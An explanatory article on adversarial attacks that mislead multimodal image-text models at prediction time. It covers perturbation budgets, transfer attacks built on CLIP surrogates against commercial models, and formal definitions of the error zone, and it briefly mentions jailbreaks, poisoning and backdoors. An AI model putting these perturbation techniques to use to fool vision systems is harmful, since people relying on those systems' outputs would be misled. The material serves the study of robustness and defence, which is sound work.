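# Misleading multimodal models at prediction time: how crafted inputs exploit the gap between what a model learned and what is true

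## What is a misleading attack at prediction time?

A multimodal model is a machine-learning system that processes two or more kinds of data together, most often images and text. A misleading attack is a deliberate change to the input of such a model that makes its output wrong. The attacker changes only the picture, sentence or recording given to the trained model, not the model itself. The change is usually so small that a person would still give the same answer. Researchers call this correct answer the ground truth, and it is normally determined by human judgement. The altered input is called an adversarial input.

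In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, for example, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) slightly changed the pixel values in a picture of an ostrich and collected descriptions of the result from 19 models. All 19 described people riding an elephant, and GPT-5.4, a commercial model from OpenAI, placed them in "a shallow river in a lush, wooded area". The elephant came from a second picture, which the models were not shown. Nie and colleagues had adjusted the ostrich picture until other, openly available models represented it as similar to the elephant picture. The same method led most models to describe a close-up of a camera as a city street with buses, pedestrians and shop signs.

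Some attacks succeed only partly, and the model's answer still includes some of the source picture. When Nie and colleagues altered a picture of a motorboat to resemble sheep in a field, Claude 4.6 described three sheep looking out of a red truck with a Yamaha boat on top, and Qwen 3.5 described a surreal, digitally manipulated scene that still had sheep in it. The attacker also needs no special access to a model when showing it the altered picture. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), commercial models queried through their ordinary browser pages described an altered picture of a buckle in terms of a cat and a bathroom.

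The term "misleading attack" comes from Sun, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, a survey of threats to multimodal models. Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, class the same attacks as attacks on integrity, while Kapoor, Pradhan and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks in Multimodal Systems*, class them as optimisation-based attacks. Security researchers commonly call them "evasion attacks". Sun and colleagues also include jailbreaks, which get a model to produce forbidden content, and inputs that only slow a model down. Both differ from the ostrich example, in which the model breaks no rule but gets the scene wrong.

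An older word for these attacks is evasion, which fits the first cases, where spammers tried to get past filters. In the early 2000s they misspelt telltale words or padded their messages with harmless ones, and researchers began to study the contest between sender and filter. In *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*, Biggio and colleagues (2013) instead calculated how to change an input so that the classifier would put it in a different class. They used the classifier's gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to the input moves the score most. In the same year Szegedy and colleagues, in *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks*, found that image-recognition networks fail under changes too small for a person to see, and that an image altered to fool one network often fools another. Attacks on models that combine images and text followed about a decade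 later. Zhang, Yi and Sang attacked both inputs at once in 2022, and Dong and colleagues tested altered images on Google's Bard chatbot in 2023.

### How a model gets from a picture to an answer

Jain and colleagues break the process into three steps. An encoder turns each input into an embedding, a list of numbers that one can treat as a point in a space. A fusion step combines the embeddings, by simply joining the lists or by letting one input steer how the model weighs the other. A decoder then produces the output. For an image X₁ and a question X₂:

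Z₁ = E₁(X₁), Z₂ = E₂(X₂)
Z = fuse(Z₁, Z₂)
Y = g(Z)

Everything after the first line uses only the embeddings, not the pixels. If the encoder places the ostrich picture among pictures of elephants, the later steps can run exactly as designed and still return an elephant.

The positions in that space come from training. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, is the standard example. It has one encoder for images and one for text, and it learned from images paired with captions. In each training step, the model receives a batch of N pairs and computes how close each image embedding is to each caption embedding, which gives N² scores. Training adjusts both encoders so that the N scores of true pairs rise and the other N² − N fall. This method, called contrastive training, places matching images and texts close together in one shared space.

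A model of this kind, called a dual encoder, outputs embeddings rather than text. To classify a picture, a user embeds a few candidate captions ("a photo of an ostrich", "a photo of an elephant") and picks the one whose embedding is nearest to the picture's. To search a collection, the user ranks its images by their embeddings' distance from the query's. An attack on a dual encoder therefore produces a wrong match or a wrong ranking.

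Text-generating models such as LLaVA and GPT-4 pass the image embeddings to a language model, which processes them alongside the prompt and writes its answer piece by piece. MiniGPT-4, which Sun and colleagues used in some of their tests, joins the image encoder from BLIP-2 to the language model Vicuna-13B. An attack on such a model makes it write a false sentence, which can be false in any number of ways because the model has no fixed list of answers. Developers often build these models with encoders that someone else has trained, and Jain and colleagues point out that the models inherit the encoders' weaknesses. Noise that fools an image classifier can also cause errors in the larger model.

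### Attacks on the answer and attacks on the training

Sun and colleagues sort threats to a model by which flow of information the attacker interferes with. Misleading attacks interfere with prediction, while poisoning, which they call "mislearning", interferes with training. In poisoning, the attacker slips false examples into the training data, and the model learns the wrong thing. To test detection methods, they poisoned 500 captioned dog pictures by replacing the word "dog" with "cat" in the captions. A backdoor is a variant of poisoning in which the false examples teach the model to misbehave whenever a particular trigger appears. Their third group is attacks that extract private training data from a model's outputs.

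Misleading a model and poisoning it differ greatly in practice. To poison a model, an attacker needs access to its training data, and the resulting fault can affect everyone who uses the model. Misleading it only requires submitting an input and leaves the model unchanged, so the next ordinary photograph of an ostrich will get the same answer as before. Cleaning the training data, an obvious remedy for poisoning, does not remove the crafted picture.

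AnyDoor, an attack that Sun and colleagues reproduced, behaves like a backdoor but does not involve tampering with training. The attacker adds the perturbation to the image afterwards, for instance in a border six pixels wide. Sun and colleagues classify it as a misleading attack, which seems right if the difference between the two categories is whether anyone has tampered with the model.

### What the attacker wants and what the attacker knows

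An untargeted attack aims at any wrong answer, a targeted attack at one particular wrong answer. Jain and colleagues write both as searches for a change δ to the input X. The loss L measures how far the model's output F(X + δ) lies from some reference answer:

Untargeted: choose δ to maximise L(F(X + δ), true answer)
Targeted: choose δ to minimise L(F(X + δ), chosen answer)

It is easy to tell whether either search has succeeded against a classifier, but free text needs a looser rule. In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026), an untargeted attack aims for a description that no longer reflects the main content of the original image, and a targeted attack aims for one that fits the target image. To score targeted attacks, Nie and colleagues have the attacked model describe both the adversarial picture and the target picture, and a language model rates the similarity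 of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. A score above 0.5 counts as a success, and the attack success rate is the share of attacks that succeed. The scoring instructions place "same subject but different perspectives or missing details" between 0.5 and 0.7, so an attack can succeed without producing a close match. A stricter threshold lowers every rate, and figures from studies with different rules are hard to compare.

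Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker can read the model's parameters and compute its gradients, as anyone can with an openly published model. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's inputs and outputs. Nie and colleagues explain that a black-box attacker can either send the model many queries and learn from its replies, or build the adversarial input on a different, open model, called a surrogate, and hope that it transfers to the target. The ostrich picture was made the second way, with three versions of CLIP as surrogates and no queries to the attacked models until the picture was finished. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) explains that transfer matters for commercial systems because attackers can't access their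 parameters, gradients or internal features.

Grey-box attacks lie in between, but studies differ in how they use the labels. Sun and colleagues reserve "white-box" for attackers with full access, including to the training data and defences, and use "grey-box" for those who know only some components, such as the encoder. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, however, uses "white-box" for an attacker with full access to the image encoder. The same attacker could therefore be given either label, so it is worth checking which components the attacker could access in each study.

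Most published studies assume the attacker has little access to the model. Jain and colleagues tabulated 65 studies of attacks and vulnerabilities, covering jailbreaks and poisoning as well as wrong answers. The attacker was black-box in 36 studies, white-box in 16 and grey-box in 4, while 9 mixed several levels of access. Images or video appeared in 58 of the 65 studies and audio in only 9, so there is much less evidence on audio.

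### How large a change may the attacker make?

Without a limit on how much an attacker can change an image, the problem would be trivial, because the attacker could replace a picture of an ostrich with one of an elephant. Researchers therefore set a perturbation budget, written ε, which for images is usually the most that any pixel value may change. A colour image normally stores each pixel as three whole numbers between 0 and 255, for red, green and blue. A budget of 8/255 lets each number change by up to 8, about 3% of the range, so a red value of 120 could become anything from 112 to 128. A budget of 16/255, about 6% of the range, allows anything from 104 to 136. Values near 0 or 255 have less room to change because they must stay within the range.

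These steps are small, but the attacker can choose a different one for each value. Even a 224 by 224 pixel picture has 150,528 values, and a budget of 8/255 allows 17 settings for each. Random noise of the same size would mostly cancel out, but an attacker picks the combination that pushes the embedding in one direction. Nie and colleagues work mainly at 16/255 and also test 8/255 and 12/255. At 16/255, their average change was 0.037 of the range, or between nine and ten steps, so the attack uses a good part of its budget across the whole picture.

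Other rules suit other attacks. The one just described limits the largest single change (mathematicians write it as a bound on the L∞ norm). A bound on the L₀ norm instead limits how many values may change and not by how much, and so permits a few conspicuous pixels. Text has no brightness to shift, so attackers there swap characters or words. In a multimodal model each input can have a budget of its own, and the damage adds up. Sun and colleagues tested this on CLIP, with the task of finding the right caption for a picture:

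| What the attacker changed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.9% |
| One word or word fragment of the text | 61.8% |
| The image | 28.8% |
| Both, independently | 17.0% |
| Both, in coordination | 6.6% |

A budget is a proxy for the real requirement, which is that the true answer stays the same. It excludes many changes that meet this requirement. Kapoor and colleagues list rotation, warping, colour shifts and small patches among the known methods, and a slight rotation can change thousands of pixel values by far more than 16 steps while the picture still shows an ostrich. *When Surfaces Lie* (2026) uses a perturbation modelled on wrinkles, after which models' captions described several cars on an empty road. Changes within the budget can also be noticeable. One model tested by Nie and colleagues described an altered picture as distorted and glitched, although it went on to describe boats,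 as the attackers intended. Nie and colleagues measure imperceptibility by the average size of the change, which is not enough to determine whether a person would notice it.

### Adding noise and changing structure

Sun and colleagues divide misleading attacks into two families. Perturbation-based attacks add crafted noise, as in the ostrich picture. Structure-based attacks rearrange the input without adding noise, for example by moving a written instruction from the prompt into the image or by shuffling the options of a multiple-choice question. Some models change their choice when the options are shuffled, although a person who knows the answer would still pick it.

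To bring both families under one description, the survey borrows a formula from communications engineering, the Shannon–Hartley theorem:

C = B log₂(1 + S/N)

In the formula's original use, C is the rate at which a channel can carry information, B is the channel's bandwidth, S is the signal power and N is the noise power. Sun and colleagues interpret S as the task-relevant meaning that a model can extract from an input and N as whatever disturbs it. Crafted noise raises N and a confusing structure lowers S, and both reduce C. If S/N drops from 3 to 1, C drops by half.

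They present the formula as an aid to interpretation, and it should be treated only as that. In engineering, noise is random and has no content, but the noise in a targeted attack has a great deal. When Nie and colleagues amplified their perturbations to make them visible, the outlines of objects from the target picture appeared. Such a perturbation both obscures the ostrich and introduces the elephant, and a falling C accounts only for the loss of the ostrich.

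In Sun and colleagues' table of attacks, all five structure-based entries are labeled "jailbreak", and only the one that shuffles the options clearly concerns a model's accuracy. Pixel budgets don't apply to structural attacks, so the test has to be directly whether a person would still give the same answer. Sun and colleagues nevertheless trace both families to a single cause. They argue that every trained model has an "error zone" of inputs it gets wrong, which exists before any attack, and that both kinds of attack push inputs into it.

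## What exactly is the error zone?

*Making Machine Learning Robust Against Adversarial Inputs* (Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot, 2018) uses a drawing to illustrate the errors that attackers exploit. Each point in the drawing is an input that belongs to one of two classes. One line is the true boundary between the classes, and the other is the boundary the model learned in training. The lines run close together but do not coincide, which leaves narrow strips between them. The model misclassifies inputs in these strips because they lie on one side of the true boundary and on the other side of the learned one.

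Their running example is a model that reads road signs for a self-driving car. An attacker can slightly alter a picture of a stop sign so that it crosses the learned boundary but not the true one, and the model then classes the sign as "yield". Goodfellow and colleagues add the condition that the attacker must not change the sign's true class. Someone who paints a yield symbol over the stop sign has made a yield sign, and a model that reads it as one is right. Similarly, a program altered to fool a malware detector must still run and do its damage.

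### A definition and a worked example

Write c(x) for the correct answer to an input x, and h(x) for the model's answer. Then:

Error zone = all inputs x for which h(x) ≠ c(x)

The error zone is the set of inputs that learning theorists call the error region. It depends only on the model and the truth, so it exists whether or not anyone attacks the model. An attacker who starts from an input x with a budget ε can cause an error if some point of the zone lies within distance ε of x.

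In a multimodal model, x is the whole input, for example a picture together with a question, so the zone contains combinations of pictures and questions. The altered ostrich picture is in the zone when the question is "What animal is this?" but may be outside it when the question is "Is there an animal in this picture?", because "yes" is right for both ostriches and elephants. An attacker who may change both picture and text can combine any permitted picture with any permitted text, and so can reach more of the zone. This is consistent with the lower accuracy that Sun and colleagues measured when they altered both.

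For example, suppose a model's input is a single number, the brightness of a grey patch, from 0 for black to 1 for white, and every brightness is equally likely. A patch counts as "light" from 0.50 upwards and "dark" below that, but the model has learned a threshold of 0.47. The error zone is the interval from 0.47 up to 0.50, where the model classifies dark patches as light. The model is therefore wrong on 3% of randomly chosen patches.

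An attacker who can change the brightness by up to 0.05 can get an error from any patch from 0.42 up to 0.55, which is 13% of patches. Of these 13 percentage points, 3 are patches the model already got wrong. Another 5 are patches just below the zone, which the attacker brightens until the model wrongly classifies them as light. The last 5 are patches just above the zone, which the attacker has to darken below 0.50. This changes their true class to dark, while the model still classifies them as light. If the attacker may not change the true class, only 8% of patches remain.

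The ordinary error rate equals the width of the zone here only because every brightness is equally likely. If patches between 0.47 and 0.50 never occurred in ordinary use, a test on ordinary patches would find no errors, but an attacker with the same budget could still turn about 10% of those ordinary patches into errors. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, point out that adversarial inputs "might never arise in natural data". A high score on ordinary photographs is evidence that they seldom fall in the zone, but not that the zone is far from them.

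### Three definitions of a successful attack

Researchers test for errors in different ways. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found three definitions in the literature. Each compares h(x′), the model's answer on the altered input, with something different. The table applies all three to the grey patches with a budget of 0.05 and gives the share of patches from which an attack can succeed.

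| Definition | The attack succeeds if | Learned threshold 0.47 | Perfect model, threshold 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error region | h(x′) ≠ c(x′) | 13% | 0% |
| Prediction change | h(x′) ≠ h(x) | 10% | 10% |
| Corrupted instance | h(x′) ≠ c(x) | 10% | 10% |

The error-region definition compares the model's answer with the true answer for the altered input x′, so a successful attack always produces an input in the error zone. Under the prediction-change definition, which Szegedy and colleagues used, an attack succeeds if the model's answer changes, whether or not the new answer is correct. The corrupted-instance definition treats x′ as a damaged copy of x, and the model's task is to give the right answer for x.

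All three agree under two assumptions, which Diochnos and colleagues state: the model is right about the original input, and the true answer is the same for every input within the budget. Both are reasonable for a clear photograph of an ostrich and a small budget. If a model recognises the ostrich before the attack and describes an elephant afterwards, its answer has changed, and the new answer is wrong for both the original and the altered picture.

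The perfect model shows what can go wrong without the second assumption. Suppose a patch of brightness 0.48, which is dark, is brightened to 0.51, which is light. The model correctly labels the new patch "light". This is a successful attack under the prediction-change definition, because the model's answer changed, and under the corrupted-instance definition, because "light" is wrong for the original patch. The attack fails only under the error-region definition, which is the right result because the model made no mistake. Diochnos and colleagues stress that a model identical to the truth has no error region, so no attack can succeed against it under this definition.

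In other cases, an attack succeeds only under the error-region definition. Suppose the model's threshold is 0.53, and an attacker with a budget of 0.03 starts from a patch of 0.49. The attacker can reach any brightness from 0.46 to 0.52, and the model calls all of these dark. Its answer never changes, so the attack fails under the prediction-change definition. "Dark" is also right for the original patch, so the attack fails under the corrupted-instance definition too. But a patch of 0.51 is light, so the model is wrong to call it dark, and the attack succeeds under the error-region definition.

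Diochnos and colleagues show that the gap can be large in a simple learning problem. The inputs are rows of on/off switches, and the correct answer is "yes" when a certain few switches are all on. Suppose the true rule requires 5 switches, but the model has learned to require those 5 and 45 others. On random rows it errs about 3% of the time. To change the model's answer, an attacker must usually turn on all of the 50 switches that are off, which takes 25 changes on average. To reach the error region, the attacker only has to turn on whichever of the 5 relevant switches are off, which takes 2.5 changes on average. The correct answer is then "yes", but the model still answers "no". The model therefore looks about ten times as hard to attack when judged by prediction changes as when judged by errors. Diochnos and colleagues found that FIND-S, a textbook learning algorithm, often produces such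 overlong rules.

Diochnos and colleagues recommend the error-region definition as the default. The other two definitions are easier to use because an experimenter already knows h(x) and usually has a label for c(x), whereas c(x′) requires a fresh judgement about the altered input. The researchers accept them as approximations but distinguish defining an attack from estimating its success. For some tasks, the corrupted-instance definition is the right one. For example, a driver who sees a stop sign covered in graffiti needs to know what the sign was before the graffiti.

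A fourth, stricter definition requires the model's answer to the altered input to be wrong for both the original and the altered input. With two classes, this means that the altered input is in the error zone and has the same correct answer as the original. This definition gives 8% for the patches and 0% for the perfect model. It most closely matches a misleading attack, in which a person would give the same answer before and after the change. All four definitions concern only whether a suitable x′ exists within the budget, so an attacker may still be unable to find one.

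### When the truth changes and the model does not

The overlooked error at 0.51 is what Jacobsen and colleagues, in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018), call an invariance-based adversarial example. The input changes enough to alter the correct answer, but the model keeps giving the old one. In the more familiar attacks, the model's answer changes although the correct answer stays the same. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes the two as complementary failures, since a model can be too sensitive to changes irrelevant to its task and not sensitive enough to changes that matter.

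Sensitivity and invariance errors lie in the same error zone. With the learned threshold of 0.47, the model misclassifies a patch of 0.48. If an attacker reaches 0.48 from 0.46, the model's answer changes but the correct answer doesn't, so this is a sensitivity error. The same patch is an invariance error if the attacker starts from 0.51, because then only the correct answer changes.

Tramèr and colleagues tested whether this matters in practice, using MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. For each of 100 digits, they looked for the closest image of a different digit, after slight shifts and rotations, and changed the original towards it, up to a fixed limit. They asked several people to label the result. An attack succeeded if more than 70% of them agreed on a label other than the original. In one case, changing 20 pixels turned a 3 into a 5. When each pixel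 could change by up to 40% of the brightness range, the automated method changed people's answer for 37% of the digits, and altering the images by hand raised this to 88%.

They also showed these images to a model whose designers had proved that, for 87% of the test digits, no change of up to 0.4 per pixel could move its answer away from the original label. The guarantee held, but the model agreed with people on only 60% of the automatically altered digits and 12% of the hand-altered ones, the latter being about what guessing among ten digits would give. The proof covered errors in the corrupted-instance sense, so it didn't rule out the mistake of keeping the original label when the digit in the picture had really changed.

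Distance in pixel values is a poor measure of meaning. Tramèr and colleagues illustrate this with two changes to a photograph of a goldfinch. One replaces the bird with a pineapple, and the other adds random noise to the whole picture. The two changes are the same size by a common measure, the square root of the summed squared pixel changes. Any limit on this measure that allows all harmless noise of that size therefore also allows the pineapple.

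A better measure of distance would help, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a perfect one is as hard as the original task. A perfect measure would place every input closer to all inputs with the same correct answer than to any input with a different one. Anyone who had it could classify every input correctly by taking one labelled example of each class and giving each new input the label of the nearest example. So no formula for the budget can guarantee in general that the correct answer stays the same, unless the budget is so small that it also excludes many harmless changes.

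How much this affects attacks on multimodal models depends on the budget. A change of 0.4 is more than six times the 16/255 that Nie and colleagues used for the ostrich, and a photograph has far more detail than a handwritten digit. It is hard to see how a change of 16/255 could turn an ostrich into an elephant for a human viewer, so the correct answer about a photograph's main subject almost certainly stays the same. The correct answer could change for faint lettering or a distant figure, which a few brightness steps might remove.

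Invariance errors matter more for defences, because making a model ignore ever larger changes eventually makes it ignore changes that alter the correct answer. Tramèr and colleagues expected the same conflict to appear in models for photographs once those models became robust enough. As late as 2023, *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* reported that no existing method reduced invariance errors without losing robustness to ordinary perturbations.

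### What is the right answer when several are right?

So far c(x) has been a single correct answer, which suits digits and road signs. A caption is different. Flickr30K, the collection of 31,783 images that Sun and colleagues used to test CLIP, comes with five captions for each image, and people could write many more that fit equally well. The definition needs a set of acceptable answers, A(x), in place of the single answer c(x):

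Error zone = all inputs x for which h(x) is not in A(x)

When only one answer is acceptable, this reduces to the earlier definition. When many are acceptable, the prediction-change definition is no longer useful if taken literally. A model that first writes "a large bird on dry grass" and then "an ostrich standing in a field" has changed its answer, but neither answer is wrong. The corrupted-instance definition still works if it only requires h(x′) to fall outside A(x), the set of acceptable answers for the original picture.

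Nobody can list A(x) in full, and datasets contain only samples from it, so a correct answer can look like an error. In a caption-retrieval test on Flickr30K, the model has to pick a caption written for the given picture. A caption written for another picture counts as wrong, even if it describes this one accurately. CLIP was marked wrong in 22.1% of cases before any attack, and in some of those it may have picked an accurate caption.

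The edge of the error zone also depends on how much error someone chooses to accept in an answer. Claude 4.6's description of the altered motorboat picture correctly mentioned the boat, but it also mentioned sheep that weren't there. That description is acceptable if a caption only has to mention the main object, but if a caption must contain no false statements, the picture falls in the error zone.

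Some inputs may have no settled answer. Tramèr and colleagues allow for this in their formal account by adding a "garbage class" for inputs that people cannot label, and they do not count an altered digit as an invariance error if it falls into that class. Diochnos and colleagues mention images so confusing that people with little time to look might reasonably answer "I do not know". The same approach could work for captions if an answer counted as an error only when a large majority of judges found it wrong. Disputed answers would then fall between the clearly acceptable and the clearly wrong. An open question such as "What is in this picture?" makes the garbage class smaller, though, because even random static has a correct description.

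Text-generating models often choose their words partly at random, so the same input can produce an acceptable answer on one run and a false one on the next. For such a model, the definition of the error zone must also specify how often the answer has to be wrong for an input to count, for instance in at least half of the runs.

### The zone in Sun and colleagues' account

Sun and colleagues' error zone fits the definition above. They also describe attacks as lowering a model's "channel capacity", C = B log₂(1 + S/N), where S is the useful signal and N is the noise.

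The formula is mainly a way to organise the literature. Sun and colleagues surveyed 229 papers on attacks and defences and assigned 83 to noise, 42 to signal and 104 to bandwidth B, by which they mean the flow of information between a model and other parts of a larger system. Defenders might also use the scheme to decide where to intervene, for example by filtering noise from an image or extracting text hidden in it.

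They call the framework an "interpretive abstraction", and nobody could calculate an attack's success rate from it. In engineering, C is an upper limit on the rate at which a channel can reliably carry information over many transmissions, not the probability that one particular message arrives intact. The quantities on the right-hand side are also hard to quantify. Signal power in a radio receiver has a unit, but their definition gives no unit for the "meaningful information" in a photograph of an ostrich.

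Even if someone could measure S and N, the formula would leave out the direction of the change. For the model with the threshold of 0.47, brightening a patch of brightness 0.44 by 0.05 takes it to 0.49, where the model is wrong, while darkening it by the same amount takes it to 0.39, where the model is right. The signal and the size of the disturbance are the same in both cases, so C is the same too, but only the first attack succeeds. The formula also has no point at which the answer flips, because C falls smoothly as N rises.

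A high capacity can also be undesirable in this account. Sun and colleagues describe an attacker who steals private training data by raising S/N to learn more from the model's outputs. In their analysis of defences, they use the formula again for a "harm capacity", which the defender tries to lower. Each use makes sense separately, but S stands for different things in them, so a change in C has no fixed meaning unless we know whose signal S is.

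A model can match ground truth on every training example and still be wrong elsewhere, because training data are a finite collection of examples, while ground truth is a rule that assigns an answer to every possible input. Their wording of the cause, which places the error zone "between training data and ground truth", therefore also needs correcting. Suppose the brightest dark patch in the training data has a brightness of 0.44 and the dimmest light one 0.50. A learner that puts its threshold halfway between them, at 0.47, creates an error zone from 0.47 to 0.50 even though every label is correct. Conversely, a few wrong labels need not produce a zone if enough correct ones outweigh them.

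The error zone is the set of inputs on which the rule a model learned from its examples gives a different answer from the true rule or, for open-ended tasks, gives an unacceptable answer. The training data, the model's design, and the way its developers trained it all help determine where the zone lies.

Sun and colleagues argue that manipulating signal or noise "will always reveal breakpoints", because models without a "reasoning mechanism" cannot learn the relation between images and text perfectly. Any imperfect model has an error zone somewhere, so this is true if the attacker can change the input without limit. An attacker with a fixed budget may still fail, because the zone need not lie within a few brightness steps of an ordinary photograph. With a budget of 0.05, for example, 87% of the grey patches cannot be moved into the error zone.

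## Why do accurate models make errors so close to ordinary inputs?

An image classifier can label nearly all ordinary photographs correctly and still mislabel a slightly altered version of almost every one. Researchers disagree about why these errors are so close to ordinary inputs. Proposed explanations include a shortage of training examples, the geometry of spaces with thousands of dimensions, patterns that predict the label but that people do not see, shortcuts such as a typical background, and the way networks store what they have learned.

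Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers and toy problems, where researchers can train many networks and know the right answers. It applies to multimodal models mainly through their image encoders.

### Too few examples

A training set can be large enough for accuracy and still too small for robustness, meaning accuracy on inputs that an attacker may change within a budget. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, prove this for a simple model of data. Each input x is a list of d numbers and belongs to one of two classes, y = +1 or y = −1. The classes form two clouds of points, centred on θ and −θ:

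x = yθ + σg

Here g is random noise, drawn from the standard normal distribution separately for each of the d numbers. Schmidt and colleagues let the noise level σ grow with d, up to a constant times the fourth root of d. For a picture with 150,528 values, the fourth root is about 20, so if every entry of θ is 1, a single entry of x can be mostly noise.

One labelled example is still enough for 99% accuracy, with high probability. The learner multiplies the example by its label to get the weights, w = yx, and classifies each new input by the sign of its weighted sum. Each weight is unreliable, but the errors largely cancel across the sum's d terms.

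An attacker prevents this cancelling. By shifting every entry of the input by ε in whichever direction hurts, the attacker changes the sum by ε times the total size of all the weights. The noise in the weights hardly affects an ordinary sum, but it makes this total much larger. Averaging n examples shrinks the noise by a factor of √n and weakens the attack accordingly. Schmidt and colleagues show that the number of examples needed for robustness satisfies

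c / log d ≤ n / (ε²√d) ≤ c′

where c and c′ are constants, and ε is at most ¼ and not too close to zero. For a fixed ε, the requirement therefore grows roughly with √d, while ordinary accuracy still takes one example. Going from a small picture with 3,072 values to one with 150,528 multiplies √d by seven. Below the lower bound, every possible learning algorithm errs on about half of the attacked inputs, which is no better than always giving the same answer. The proof uses only one perturbation per class, so the attacker does not even have to study the classifier.

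The experiments are consistent with this explanation. Schmidt and colleagues trained a network to withstand attacks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. It correctly classified almost all of the attacked training pictures, but only 47% of attacked pictures it had not seen. It did much better on new pictures without an attack, so it was mostly the robustness that failed to carry over. On SVHN, a collection of house numbers, ordinary accuracy levelled off with fewer training pictures than accuracy under attack did.

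Their second model of data, in which each entry of an input is either +1 or −1, limits the claim. One example again suffices for ordinary accuracy, and classifiers that take a weighted sum of the entries again need many more for robustness. But if the classifier first rounds every entry to +1 or −1, it no longer needs the extra examples, because rounding removes the perturbation. How much extra data robustness requires depends on both the data and the classifier. MNIST digits, whose pixels are mostly pure black or white, resemble this second model, and a network reached about 90% accuracy on them under attack. Photographs have many shades in between, so rounding would destroy their content. *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023), which goes through the result for the two clouds, adds that robust models need more parameters as well as more data.

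### Small error zones in large spaces

In a space with many dimensions, a very small error zone can lie close to nearly every input. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied this with two spheres that share a centre, with radii 1 and 1.3. The task is to decide which sphere a point lies on. They trained a network on 50 million points in 500 dimensions and found no errors on 20 million new ones. They then attacked it by moving points only along their own sphere, which kept the correct answer the same, and found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from the starting point. By comparison, among 10,000 random points on the inner sphere, the closest two were 1.25 apart.

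The reason is that the surface of such a sphere lies almost entirely near its equator. On a globe, a polar cap with 1% of the surface begins at a latitude of about 79 degrees, and most places are far from it. In 500 dimensions, about 95% of the surface lies within 5 degrees of the equator, and a cap has to reach down to a latitude of about 6 degrees before it contains 1%. Nearly every point is then close to the cap. A cap is also the best case, because any other zone of the same size lies closer to the rest of the sphere on average. For a model with accuracy p on a sphere in n dimensions, Gilmer and colleagues estimate that the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

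Φ⁻¹(p) / √n

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. With 99% accuracy in 500 dimensions this comes to 0.10. The bound holds for any model, and networks of three different designs came close to it. Mathematicians call the underlying effect concentration of measure. Diochnos and colleagues prove a similar result for rows of on/off switches. If a model errs on 1% of random rows of 10,000 switches, an attacker has to flip only about 117 of them on average to reach an error.

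Gilmer and colleagues also show that a network can learn a badly wrong rule and still make almost no errors. One of their networks squares 500 coordinates, multiplies each square by a weight and compares the total with 1. It makes no errors if every weight lies between 0.59 and 1. After the network was trained on a million points, most weights were outside this range. Its estimated error rate was still no more than one in a hundred billion, because on a typical point the weights that are too large offset those that are too small. An attacker can cause an error by moving the point towards the coordinates with the worst weights. Even when the network started with perfect weights, further training introduced errors within 1,000 steps, because it improved the average score but made the worst case worse.

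Real data are not spheres, however, and the strongest objection comes from Gilmer and colleagues themselves. They constructed a hypothetical error region that contains 1% of MNIST digits and lies, on average, 6.59 away from a digit. An ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors only 1.3 away. The geometry of the digits does not force errors to be that close, so the network or its training must contribute. Even for the spheres, *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a method that learns a nearly perfect and robust classifier from a modest amount of data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, concludes that concentration of measure probably does not explain practical attacks by itself.

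### A worked example with random noise

Another version of the geometric argument starts from the observable mistakes that image classifiers make on noisy pictures. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) show in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that these mistakes imply others much closer to the original pictures.

Take a picture with 150,528 values, scaled from 0 to 1, and add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each value. The noise is easy to see, as 0.1 is about 25 brightness steps. Suppose a model misclassifies 1% of such noisy copies, and measure distance by the square root of the summed squared changes. Then:

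Typical length of the noise: 0.1 × √150,528 ≈ 38.8
Distance from the clean picture to the nearest error, if the boundary is flat: −0.1 × Φ⁻¹(0.01) ≈ 0.23

If the boundary is flat, only the component of the noise at right angles to it can change the answer, because the rest runs parallel to the boundary. That component has a standard deviation of 0.1, like every other, so it exceeds 0.23 in 1% of cases. Since 1% of the noisy copies cross the boundary, the boundary must be 0.23 away. An attacker can make the whole change at right angles to the boundary, so the change can be 167 times shorter than the noise. A budget of 16/255 per value allows a total length of up to 24.3, about a hundred times what this attack requires.

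Only the length of the noise grows with the number of values in the input. Ford and colleagues point out that for an input with only three values, noise of this kind has a typical length of 0.17, so the nearest error would be farther from the input than a typical noisy copy is.

The figure of 0.23 for the clean picture depends on the boundary being flat. If a model erred only on the 1% of noisy copies with the longest noise, all its errors would lie outside a large ball around the clean picture. The nearest error would be about 39 away, too far for a small change to the clean picture to reach.

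Even when the boundary isn't flat, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality limits how far most noisy copies can be from an error. If an error zone contains 1% of the copies, at least half of all the copies lie within 0.23 of it, whatever its shape. A flat boundary keeps the zone as far from them as possible. In the ball example, half of the noisy copies are within about 0.16 of an error, although the clean picture is 39 away. A model that errs on 1% of noisy copies is therefore always easy to attack from a typical noisy copy, but whether it is easy to attack from the clean picture depends on the shape of its boundary.

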